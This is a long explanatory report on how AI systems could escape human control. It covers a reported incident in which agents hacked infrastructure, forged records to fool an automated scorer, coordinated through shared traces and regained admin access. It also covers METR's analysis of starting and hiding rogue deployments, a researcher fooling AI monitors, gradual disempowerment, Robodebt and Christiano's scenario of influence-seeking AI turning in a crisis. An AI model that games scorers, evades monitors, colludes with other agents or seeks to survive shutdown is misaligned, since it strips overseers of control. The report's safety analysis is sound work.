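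Submitting a web form takes almost no ingenuity, so the false tip is a much weaker test of ability than the Hugging Face attack. Both incidents went unnoticed at first, and an agent that nobody is watching can cause trouble with ordinary skills.

METR notes that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards. It refers to an incident report that the UK's AI Security Institute published in August 2026, after agents behaved in unsanctioned ways during a cyber test. Separate groups of agents may therefore find ways to cooperate whenever they can leave traces in a shared place, even if their developers meant to keep them apart.

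### Starting a rogue deployment and keeping it going

Before the Hugging Face attack, METR had assessed whether agents inside AI companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers February 16 to March 16. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored them.

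It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR found them good at long software projects whose results are easy to check, but significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries.

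Those strengths and weaknesses explain most of the gap. To start a small deployment, an agent has to get access to some computers, launch a few processes and give them instructions. This is ordinary technical work, and the agent soon sees whether each step worked. Big AI companies run so many processes that a few more may go unnoticed.

Once investigators are looking, the agent, like Sable, has to respond to suspicious people without knowing how much they know. It may give itself away either by deleting a log or by leaving it for someone to read. The grades below show how much the demands on the agent rise.

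| Stage | Unfamiliarity | Opposition | Time to respond | Chance to retry | Who does the adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a small rogue deployment | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Hiding a large one from an active investigation | Medium | High | Medium | High | High |
| Surviving a high-priority shutdown | Medium | High | High | High | High |

A deployment with more agents is harder to hide, as would be the case with Karnofsky's millions of copies. If each agent has a 0.1% chance per day of exposing the whole deployment, a single agent has a 97% chance of staying hidden for 30 days (0.999³⁰), while a hundred agents have a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

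A larger deployment can be harder to remove, though. If responders have a 1% chance of missing each agent, they have a 63% chance of missing at least one of a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This assumes that they have to find the agents one by one, but inside an AI company they can often switch off the model that all the agents depend on.

Leftover files can also bring a rogue deployment back. On July 19, agents from a different internal OpenAI model found secret keys and attack code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. The files would have been enough even if the earlier agents had no plan for survival. Responders therefore have to remove what agents leave behind as well as the agents.

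### Has the gap narrowed since March?

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. The July incident fits that expectation in some ways. The agents' joint activity went on without permission and largely without anyone's knowledge, though it wasn't a rogue deployment in the purest sense because people at OpenAI had launched the agents. About 1,200 agents were involved, far more than a small deployment would need, and they gained access that could have made them much harder to remove.

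The agents also made some progress towards hiding what they did. At least 96 of the records METR examined, about 7%, contained false entries that the agents had created. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and setting up the trick left visible traces. METR can't rule out that it missed better-hidden cases.

But the agents falsified these entries to fool the automatic scorer, and METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people. The agents left their reasoning unaltered, so OpenAI could read their plans. An earlier experiment suggests that access to an AI's reasoning makes misbehavior much easier to catch. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also been reading the researcher's notes, they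 would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

Agents can therefore start something much bigger than METR described in the spring. There is far less evidence that they have become better at surviving a determined response. The July agents went undetected for so long mainly because people had left monitors off and failed to pass on warnings. Once OpenAI took the problem seriously, it ended most of their activity within days.

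Companies can also widen the gap again by improving their defences. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure in ExploitGym when they had the harness and instructions of its public products. These measures work best against agents like the ones in July, which were easy to notice once someone looked.

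Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is less reassured. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. Cotra could be right if future agents put as much effort into deceiving people as these agents put into deceiving the scorer.

### Gaps in the evidence

Most of the detailed evidence comes from a single incident, and OpenAI controlled access to it. The company limited METR's investigation to a period ending on July 13, before the agents took over the research cluster. It also removed some details from METR's report to protect trade secrets, though METR says it could explain every important redaction. In the spring assessment, each company could withdraw silently until it approved the release of its information, and METR acknowledges it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly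 defend or that mattered little to its conclusions.

METR also had to rely on AI to read most of the records, because many were millions of tokens long. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. METR found no sign that Sol lied, but isn't confident that METR would have noticed.

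The agents' aims limit the evidence further, because they were trying to pass a test. Some knowingly ended their own runs to help the others, and in early July they made so much noise that they crashed the software store. A system trying to keep power would have good reasons to avoid both. As of June, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. That makes such an attempt seem less likely for now, but it also means nobody has seen how well current agents would hide and defend themselves if survival were their goal.

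## Gradual disempowerment: control lost through ordinary work

OpenAI could end the Hugging Face intrusion because it owned the computers the agents depended on and wanted the agents gone. People might find it much harder to stop AI systems that do useful work with everyone's permission. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government to such systems. No AI would have to plan this or deceive anyone, and it could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

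### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues think this is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They think it is also because the systems depend on people's work and cooperation, which limits how badly people can be neglected. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

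In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Farmers, drivers and baristas provide coffee to earn money, and customers can buy it because they are paid for their own work. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose that income, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for the complex tasks as well.

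Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials, and citizens who obey most laws voluntarily. Historically, this need has encouraged them to fund schools and extend political rights. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies could do the same. If it also used AI for its police and army, it wouldn't have to worry about soldiers refusing an order.

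The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss could keep such an idea going. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows a pattern of behaviour spreading partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

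Changes in one area would speed up changes in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that profit on lobbying and advertising, much as tobacco companies spent theirs for decades. Even a sensible remedy in one area could move the problem to another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, people could still buy things, but they would rely for that income on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

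Competition makes it hard for a firm to opt out of automation, and a country that insists on human oversight may fall behind its neighbours. People also have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves fewer skilled workers and makes automation even more attractive.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a path to the more extreme outcome in which capable AI becomes widely used, people lose their jobs, and they eventually can't pay for basic needs. It treats the process as unintentional, with many AI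 systems involved and no single decisive event.

### Robodebt: a simple rule replaces human judgement

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an automated system can take over official decisions and get them badly wrong. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a regulator's overview of the public inquiry, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's income evenly over a period.

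Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Tax records show an income of A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The person therefore appears to have earned A$13,000 during the 13 fortnights on benefits, failed to report it, and to owe the government money. Averaging works for people with steady incomes, but many people claim benefits because their incomes aren't steady.

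The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. LSJ, the Australian lawyers' journal, reports that by late 2016 the government had gone from a limited release to sending more than 20,000 debt notices a week. *Accountability and justice*, which called for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

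The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says the scheme continued despite several official inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. The New Daily (2023) reports that officials also ignored serious questions and advice about whether it was legal.

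Late in 2019, the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful, and the government said it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. In 2020, the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims. It also cut to zero every debt calculated even partly by averaging, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. A later government set up the Commission in August 2022, after promising one in its election campaign.

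The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported on July 7, 2023, and made 57 recommendations. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Albanese Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The planners had suggested the scheme would save A$1.5 billion, but according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, the Commission found that it cost the government a net A$565 million.

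Robodebt wasn't AI in the modern sense. Its software didn't learn, and it applied the same programmed calculation to irregular incomes as to any others. The people who kept the scheme running did all the adapting, by defending it in public and continuing it after tribunals had rejected its method. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. A system can therefore replace human judgement on a large scale without being able to handle anything new.

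But the case is only a partial example of lost control. Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to a particular person or group and a particular level. Welfare recipients lost control of their finances for years, while ministers could have ended the scheme at any time.

### What it took to stop the scheme

Australians could correct Robodebt because several things still worked, and some of them might not work in a society that relied much more on AI.

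The mistake was simple enough that a lawyer could show a judge in a few minutes why half a year's wages don't prove that someone worked all year. If a neural network had calculated the debts from hundreds of factors, a recipient might have been able to show that one debt was wrong but not what was wrong with the method. The Commission recommended that the government publish its business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and that it consider creating a body to audit automated decisions.

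The reviewers were also independent of the system they were reviewing. Tribunal members read the law for themselves and rejected averaging. If they had relied on an AI system that shared the department's assumptions, they might have approved the debts.

The government had less to lose by stopping the scheme than by keeping it, since the department could give up averaging and still pay benefits. If one AI system had handled every payment and nobody remembered how to do it any other way, a court might have hesitated to turn the system off even after declaring it unlawful. The government also had reason to obey the court and care about voters, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to weaken.

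All of this matters more because the correction took four years and four months. If an office loses 5% each year of the staff who can do the work without AI, about 80% of them remain when the ruling comes. If it loses 20% a year, only 38% remain, and the office may need to retrain people before it can comply.

Australia has since tightened its rules. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney finds that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons governments adopt such schemes. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' view that people can correct one system after another while the incentives that produced those systems remain.

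### How carefully people check AI's work

If an institution keeps people in charge of its AI systems, their control is limited by how well they check the systems' work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested such checking with 2,784 online workers. Each looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether a figure attributed to an AI was correct. The researchers had written the figures by hand and planted errors modelled on those that LLMs make.

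Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the others and let more errors through. Bengio and colleagues cite the experiment in discussing automation bias, the tendency to trust automated suggestions too much. But these participants also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, so the extra work made people more willing to accept figures without making them less accurate.

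The kind of error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the accounting rules. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. As AI systems stop making obvious slips, a larger share of their remaining errors may be the kind that reviewers miss.

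The experiment supports the claim that human review can be weak, but it provides little evidence about whether review gets weaker over the years. Participants spent an average of about nine minutes on the ten tables and had no stake in the result. Professionals may be more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four studies all tested experts on tasks that matched their work.

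Sometimes an institution has a good reason to reduce human involvement. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which Swedish radiologists used AI to screen for breast cancer. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and the number of readings fell by 44%. In another trial, doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One trial with written cases doesn't justify removing doctors from diagnosis, but if such results held in practice, a hospital that kept its doctors in charge would get worse diagnoses. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of pressure to reduce human involvement.

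### Whether people lose the skill to do without AI

Reviewers can overrule an AI system only if they can still do the work themselves. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. They had started using AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Across 1,443 examinations done without AI, the share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

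A more recent Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

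| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases. The trial was also large enough to show that a drop like the Polish one was unlikely. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27% (an odds ratio of about 0.73), while the odds ratio for all endoscopists in Norway was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.11. However, three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

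Together, the studies leave it uncertain whether doctors lose skill after some months of AI use. They also can't show the longer-term effects, because all of these doctors had learned to work without AI, and a doctor who had always used it would have no earlier skill to fall back on.

### How much work AI does so far

AI is now common at work but takes up a small share of working hours. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports a European Central Bank survey, published in November, in which 44% of employed respondents used AI at least weekly and about 18% daily. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites a national tracker in which the share of US workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026. This use took up only 6.3% of working hours.

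The benefits are concentrated too. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2026 survey in which the 9% of American workers who each save at least eight hours a week with AI accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Most workers (55%) don't use AI regularly. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports from Gallup's polling that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in mental effort.

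These figures support the claim that people adopt AI readily. They are much weaker evidence that people are giving up control, because a clerk who has AI polish an email and an official who approves whatever AI recommends each count as one user. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more useful measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised. If those measures rose quickly, the argument for gradual disempowerment would be much stronger, even if the number of users stayed the same.

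### Grading the scenario

The grades below apply to what the AI systems have to do.

| Stage | Unfamiliarity | Opposition | Time to respond | Chance to retry | Who does the adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over routine decisions | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Continuing as human checks weaken | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Outlasting public resistance | Low | High | Low | Low | Low |
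| Handling the exceptions | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Running an economy that no longer needs people | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The early stages of gradual disempowerment require AI systems to handle less novelty than any stage of a takeover or a rogue deployment. An institution chooses the tasks, reorganises its work to suit the software, and tries again if a product disappoints. When people criticise the system, managers and ministers usually defend it, as they did with Australia's Robodebt scheme, so the AI doesn't have to respond.

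*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* similarly classes gradual disempowerment as accidental rather than adversarial, because no intelligent opponent adapts to what responders do. For accidental cases it recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic stops like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Circuit breakers would suit a case like Robodebt, where a sudden jump in debt notices could have triggered a pause. They would help less once an economy relied on AI, because people would soon need to switch the systems back on and would depend on them as much as before.

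### Would exceptions keep people indispensable?

Institutions deal with unusual cases every day. For example, a claimant might have two employers and a disabled child, a supplier might go bankrupt, or a new law might contradict an old one. If AI could handle only routine cases, institutions would still need people for the rest, which would give those people bargaining power.

They might not need many people, though. A benefits office might have 10,000 cases a week, of which 5% are unusual. If a routine case takes 15 minutes and an unusual one takes an hour, the week's work takes 2,875 hours, enough for about 82 staff working 35 hours each. Once AI handles the routine cases, 500 hours remain, enough for about 14 staff. Those 14 could still stop the office by striking, but the other 68 no longer could. New staff would also see only unusual cases, which would make it harder to learn what a normal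 one looks like.

The software also has to recognise which cases are unusual. If it treats one in five of them as routine, it mishandles 100 people a week without staff seeing their files. Robodebt mishandled people with irregular incomes in this way. An institution can tolerate such mistakes for a long time if the people harmed can't penalise it. A bank's largest client will soon complain if the bank mishandles its account, but a welfare agency may face no consequences until a court intervenes. Institutions can therefore hand over decisions to systems that handle exceptions badly, even when this harms the public.

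The objection is much stronger against the later stages. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will become a better alternative to people in almost every role, including the complex ones. A system that failed whenever something unusual happened couldn't fill those roles. In their chart of wages, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. But the chart is based on the assumption that the share of tasks only people can do falls to zero. If unusual cases kept that share well above zero, the collapse might never happen.

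Gradual disempowerment therefore doesn't require AI to scheme, but its complete form requires AI that can handle novelty at work. Current models may be closer to this than the models available when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025. But unusual cases in office work often involve vague goals and slow feedback, and there is still little evidence on how well AI handles such work.

### Would people resist?

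People who see their influence shrinking could vote, strike, sue or boycott. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same trend to weaken these forms of resistance. A strike achieves little when AI can replace the strikers, and companies can use their growing wealth to influence lawmakers and public opinion. If some countries limited AI to protect their citizens, the most powerful economies might be those where citizens had the least power. Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxing AI revenue and legally requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

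Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues' account, like a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, leaves out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. In both accounts, every feedback loop makes matters worse. Jedlička expects people to form movements and counter-movements, and countries to adopt AI at different speeds. People also tend to push back when they feel somebody is restricting their freedom, which psychologists call reactance.

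Expectations alone could set off such a reaction. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take away their influence might act long before it could. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks it could be as disruptive as the technology itself. The upheaval wouldn't necessarily leave people in control, but the possibility of it makes a smooth loss of power less likely.

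The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and regulation. But they concentrate on how these could fail, and Robodebt supports Jedlička on this point. Welfare recipients are among the least powerful people, yet they won with the help of lawyers, tribunals and public criticism. Each rejected debt added to the case against the scheme, and this kind of feedback loop slows disempowerment.

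Robodebt was also unusually easy to resent because it sent its victims a bill. In relative disempowerment, most people might receive cheaper goods, faster services and a rising income at every step, while steadily losing influence over decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them. People who are comfortable may not organise until something goes badly wrong, and by then they may be too dependent on AI systems to switch them off. They would have the least time to act if a crisis hit many of those systems at once.

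## Automated institutions in a crisis: Paul Christiano's 2019 scenario

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described how a crisis could turn a slow dependence on AI into a sudden disaster. In the essay's first part, institutions come to pursue what they can measure instead of what people want. In the second, AI systems that seek influence behave well for years, until a shock gives them a reason to stop. The essay describes what happens if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what people intend. Christiano thought they would probably succeed well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

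### Getting what can be measured

Trial and error works well when results are quick and clear. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use this method to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick measurement would show whether he chose well. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects measurable goals to crowd out those that are hard to measure.

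Suppose a police force rewards its AI systems for reducing complaints and making people feel safe. At first the systems do this by preventing crime. Later they find that it is easier to hide failures and discourage complaints. People notice and add a better measure, but the systems learn to game that too. Christiano thinks these fixes will eventually become too complicated for people to design, and that experts will disagree about whether anything is wrong because incomes will be rising.

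One commenter on the essay expects people to avoid this by using AI to improve their own reasoning. That would work if they could tell good advice from persuasive advice, but Christiano gives that distinction as an example of something hard to measure.

### Why many systems might turn at once

Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake will score well too, because people give more work to systems that get good results. Testing for good character doesn't necessarily help, since such a system has reason to seem nice. It may therefore spend years doing useful, familiar work.

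Suppose a system has 10 units of influence. If it turns against people, it ends up with 50 units if they can't recover, and none if they recover and shut it down. It therefore gains influence on average by turning when the chance p that people can't recover is above 20% (50p > 10). In ordinary times p is close to zero. A war or a serious cyberattack might raise it to 25% for many systems at the same moment. Each system that turns makes recovery less likely and raises p for the rest, so they could all turn together without having agreed on a plan.

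Another commenter objects that the most influential systems have the most to lose, so they would police the others. In the example, a system with 40 units would turn only if p exceeded 80%. A third commenter answers that such a system might expect people to take back its influence later. If it expected to keep only 10 of its 40 units, the threshold would fall to 20% again. This commenter also cites China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without close coordination.

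The system also has to estimate p in a crisis unlike any before it, and a system that estimates p badly may turn too early.

### Takeover, recovery or collapse

Christiano describes the crisis as a cascade. A local shock causes a few automated systems to fail, their failure enlarges the disturbance, and conditions move further and further from those that other systems were trained on. Frightened people also make mistakes. The essay alternates between systems that deliberately turn on people and systems that simply break, but turning on people requires very different abilities from breaking. The crisis could end in three ways.

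In a *takeover*, AI systems improvise well enough to keep control while people try to remove them. Christiano's scenario ends this way, with the surviving systems too sophisticated to get rid of. In a *recovery*, the AI systems fail and people run things themselves until the systems are repaired or replaced. In a *collapse*, the AI systems fail and people can't take over in time.

AI systems that handle novelty poorly are less likely to take over, but the same weakness causes a collapse. Systems that coped better with the shock would keep the electricity on and the food moving. Once the systems fail, people have to improvise, possibly in institutions they no longer understand. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano suggests that people could lose this understanding because they will automate even the work of learning a field and applying AI to it.

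Whether people recover depends on whether they can finish repairs before supplies run out. For example, a region might have five crews that can each restore one failed system a day, and enough food, fuel and medicine for a week. If ten systems fail, the crews finish in two days. If a hundred fail together, the crews need 20 days, but supplies run out after seven. The crews are equally skilled in both cases, and recovering from the ten failures would have made the region seem well prepared.

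| Stage | Unfamiliarity | Opposition | Time to respond | Chance to retry | Who does the adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming indispensable | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Turning on people at the right moment | High | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Keeping control afterwards | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |

The table has no separate row for collapse. Once people depend on AI systems, those systems can cause a collapse without doing anything well.

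### Does a collapse count as loss of control?

An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date", and whether a collapse of automated institutions counts depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as requiring AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control. Software that keeps sending bad instructions to a power grid, and that nobody can override, would meet this requirement, but software that had stopped running would not, even if millions of people were without power.

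Uuk and colleagues define loss of control more broadly, as beginning when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A malfunction can qualify even without power-seeking by the system. Chin and colleagues define control by what people can achieve, so a collapse would count even if every AI system had stopped working.

The fast version of this scenario fits the category that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* calls a "cascade event", in which failures spread among AI systems faster than people can oversee them, without any of the systems intending it. The paper compares such events to flash crashes in financial markets.

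### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The best-known flash crash hit US markets on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. Share indices that had already fallen by more than 4% dropped another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission traced the start of the crash to the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. Their report, published on September 30, 2010, is on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

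| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-speed trading firms sell contracts they have just bought, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These firms trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
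| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software stops E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to rise |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at reasonable prices |

The fund's program had one main rule: sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This would have been sensible if high volume had meant many buyers, but the high-speed firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. If their trading raised the volume from 50,000 contracts a minute to 150,000, the program's sales would rise from 4,500 to 13,500, although nobody new wanted to buy. Every program worked as designed, and the trouble came from how the programs reacted to one another.

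A second problem followed in individual shares. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and some firms withdrew from the market. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but together the pauses left some shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from those moments earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The extreme prices came from stub quotes, which are placeholder offers that nobody expected to use.

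CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, says the five-second pause started the recovery by giving traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. Because the exchange had installed the rule that triggered the pause beforehand, the pause could interrupt the feedback loop before anyone had diagnosed it. The main indices closed about 3% down on the day.

### Forecasts that failed in the pandemic

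The COVID-19 pandemic caused slower failures in systems that predicted people's behavior. Électricité de France (EDF), the main French electricity supplier, forecasts demand with a statistical model that adds up the effects of temperature, the day of the week, the previous day's demand and other factors. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that such models usually have an average error of around 1%. In the first weeks of the March 2020 lockdown, the error rose to around 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

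The model predicted that demand would jump on Mondays, but with businesses closed, demand looked like a Saturday's every day. Obst and colleagues tested ways to correct the model on data from 2012 to June 2020. An unmodified version had an error of 4.8% in the first month of the lockdown. When the researchers gave one version the information that a break had occurred and let it adjust quickly to new data, the error fell to 2.7%.

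Italy had locked down a week earlier, so they also tried applying the changes seen there to France. During the first two days, this reduced the typical error from 3,005 megawatts to 1,984. But Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the error was 6.1% with the Italian adjustment and 3.1% without it.

The best result for the first month, 2.5%, came from combining a dozen forecasts. One of them treated every day as a Saturday. It was poor by itself, but it helped the combination because it was too low when the others were too high. Institutions that all use the same forecast don't have this protection.

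Banks had similar trouble. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) describes an August 2020 survey of 26 banks, about 35% of which said the pandemic had made their machine learning models perform worse. The survey couldn't establish how much this affected their business. None of the banks expected the pandemic to make machine learning less important to them, so these problems apparently did little to reduce their reliance on it.

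These models were much simpler than today's LLMs. An LLM given news reports would have had information about the lockdown, though it might still have wrongly predicted how much electricity people would use.

### Why people could recover

In both cases, people could still judge the situation and act without relying on the failing systems. Traders had their own estimates of what shares were worth and money to buy them. EDF's experts knew why demand had fallen, had the authority to change the forecast, and could compare it with actual demand soon afterwards. The failing systems also were not trying to make things worse. If the trading programs had been trying to keep prices low, they could have used the five-second pause to prepare their next orders.

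A more recent failure shows how much can depend on a few people who understand a system. In October 2025, automated software at the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) deleted a plan that directed customers to one of its databases, because the plan looked out of date even though it was in use. According to AWS, the deletion immediately removed all the database's addresses in one region and left the software unable to apply any new plan. Operators had to repair it by hand, and the automation would have stayed stuck if nobody had known how.

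### Failures among AI agents

AI agents can pass mistakes to one another in much the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study by Barrak in which agents divided their work into planning, carrying out the plan and criticising the result. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. An AI reviewer therefore won't necessarily catch a mistake. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that early errors can set a group on a path that becomes increasingly hard to recover from.

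AI systems can also fail together without one failure causing another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) examines whether many agents built on one model could endanger an institution even if each looks acceptable when tested alone. Suppose 20 banks each use an AI system with a 5% chance of failing in a crisis. On average, one bank fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least half of the banks fail is about one in 90 million. If all 20 use the same model and it fails for all of them or for none, the average is still one, but there is a 5% chance that every bank fails. A regulator who tested the banks one at a time would find the same 5% chance of failure in both cases.

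If the banks split evenly between two unrelated models, the chance that all of them fail drops to 0.25%, but the chance that at least ten fail rises to almost 10%. The split is an improvement only if the economy can manage with half its banks.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the AI need not keep running, because in a fragile enough system one action could start failures that spread through existing dependencies. It adds that anyone who claims this could happen should specify the action, how the failures would spread, and which safeguards would have to fail. Christiano's essay doesn't specify these, which makes it hard to say how likely the crisis it describes is.

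Evidence about correlated failures among agents in deployed systems is also limited, according to Bengio and colleagues. The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. Agents that can reason about a strange situation might stop sooner, or might find new ways to make it worse.

### Warnings and rehearsals

People may notice correlated failures while the failures are still small. After the flash crash, CME Group called for an end to stub quotes and for uniform rules on cancelling obviously mistaken trades, and a joint advisory committee published recommendations the following February. A series of such incidents would give institutions time to find out which of their systems fail together.

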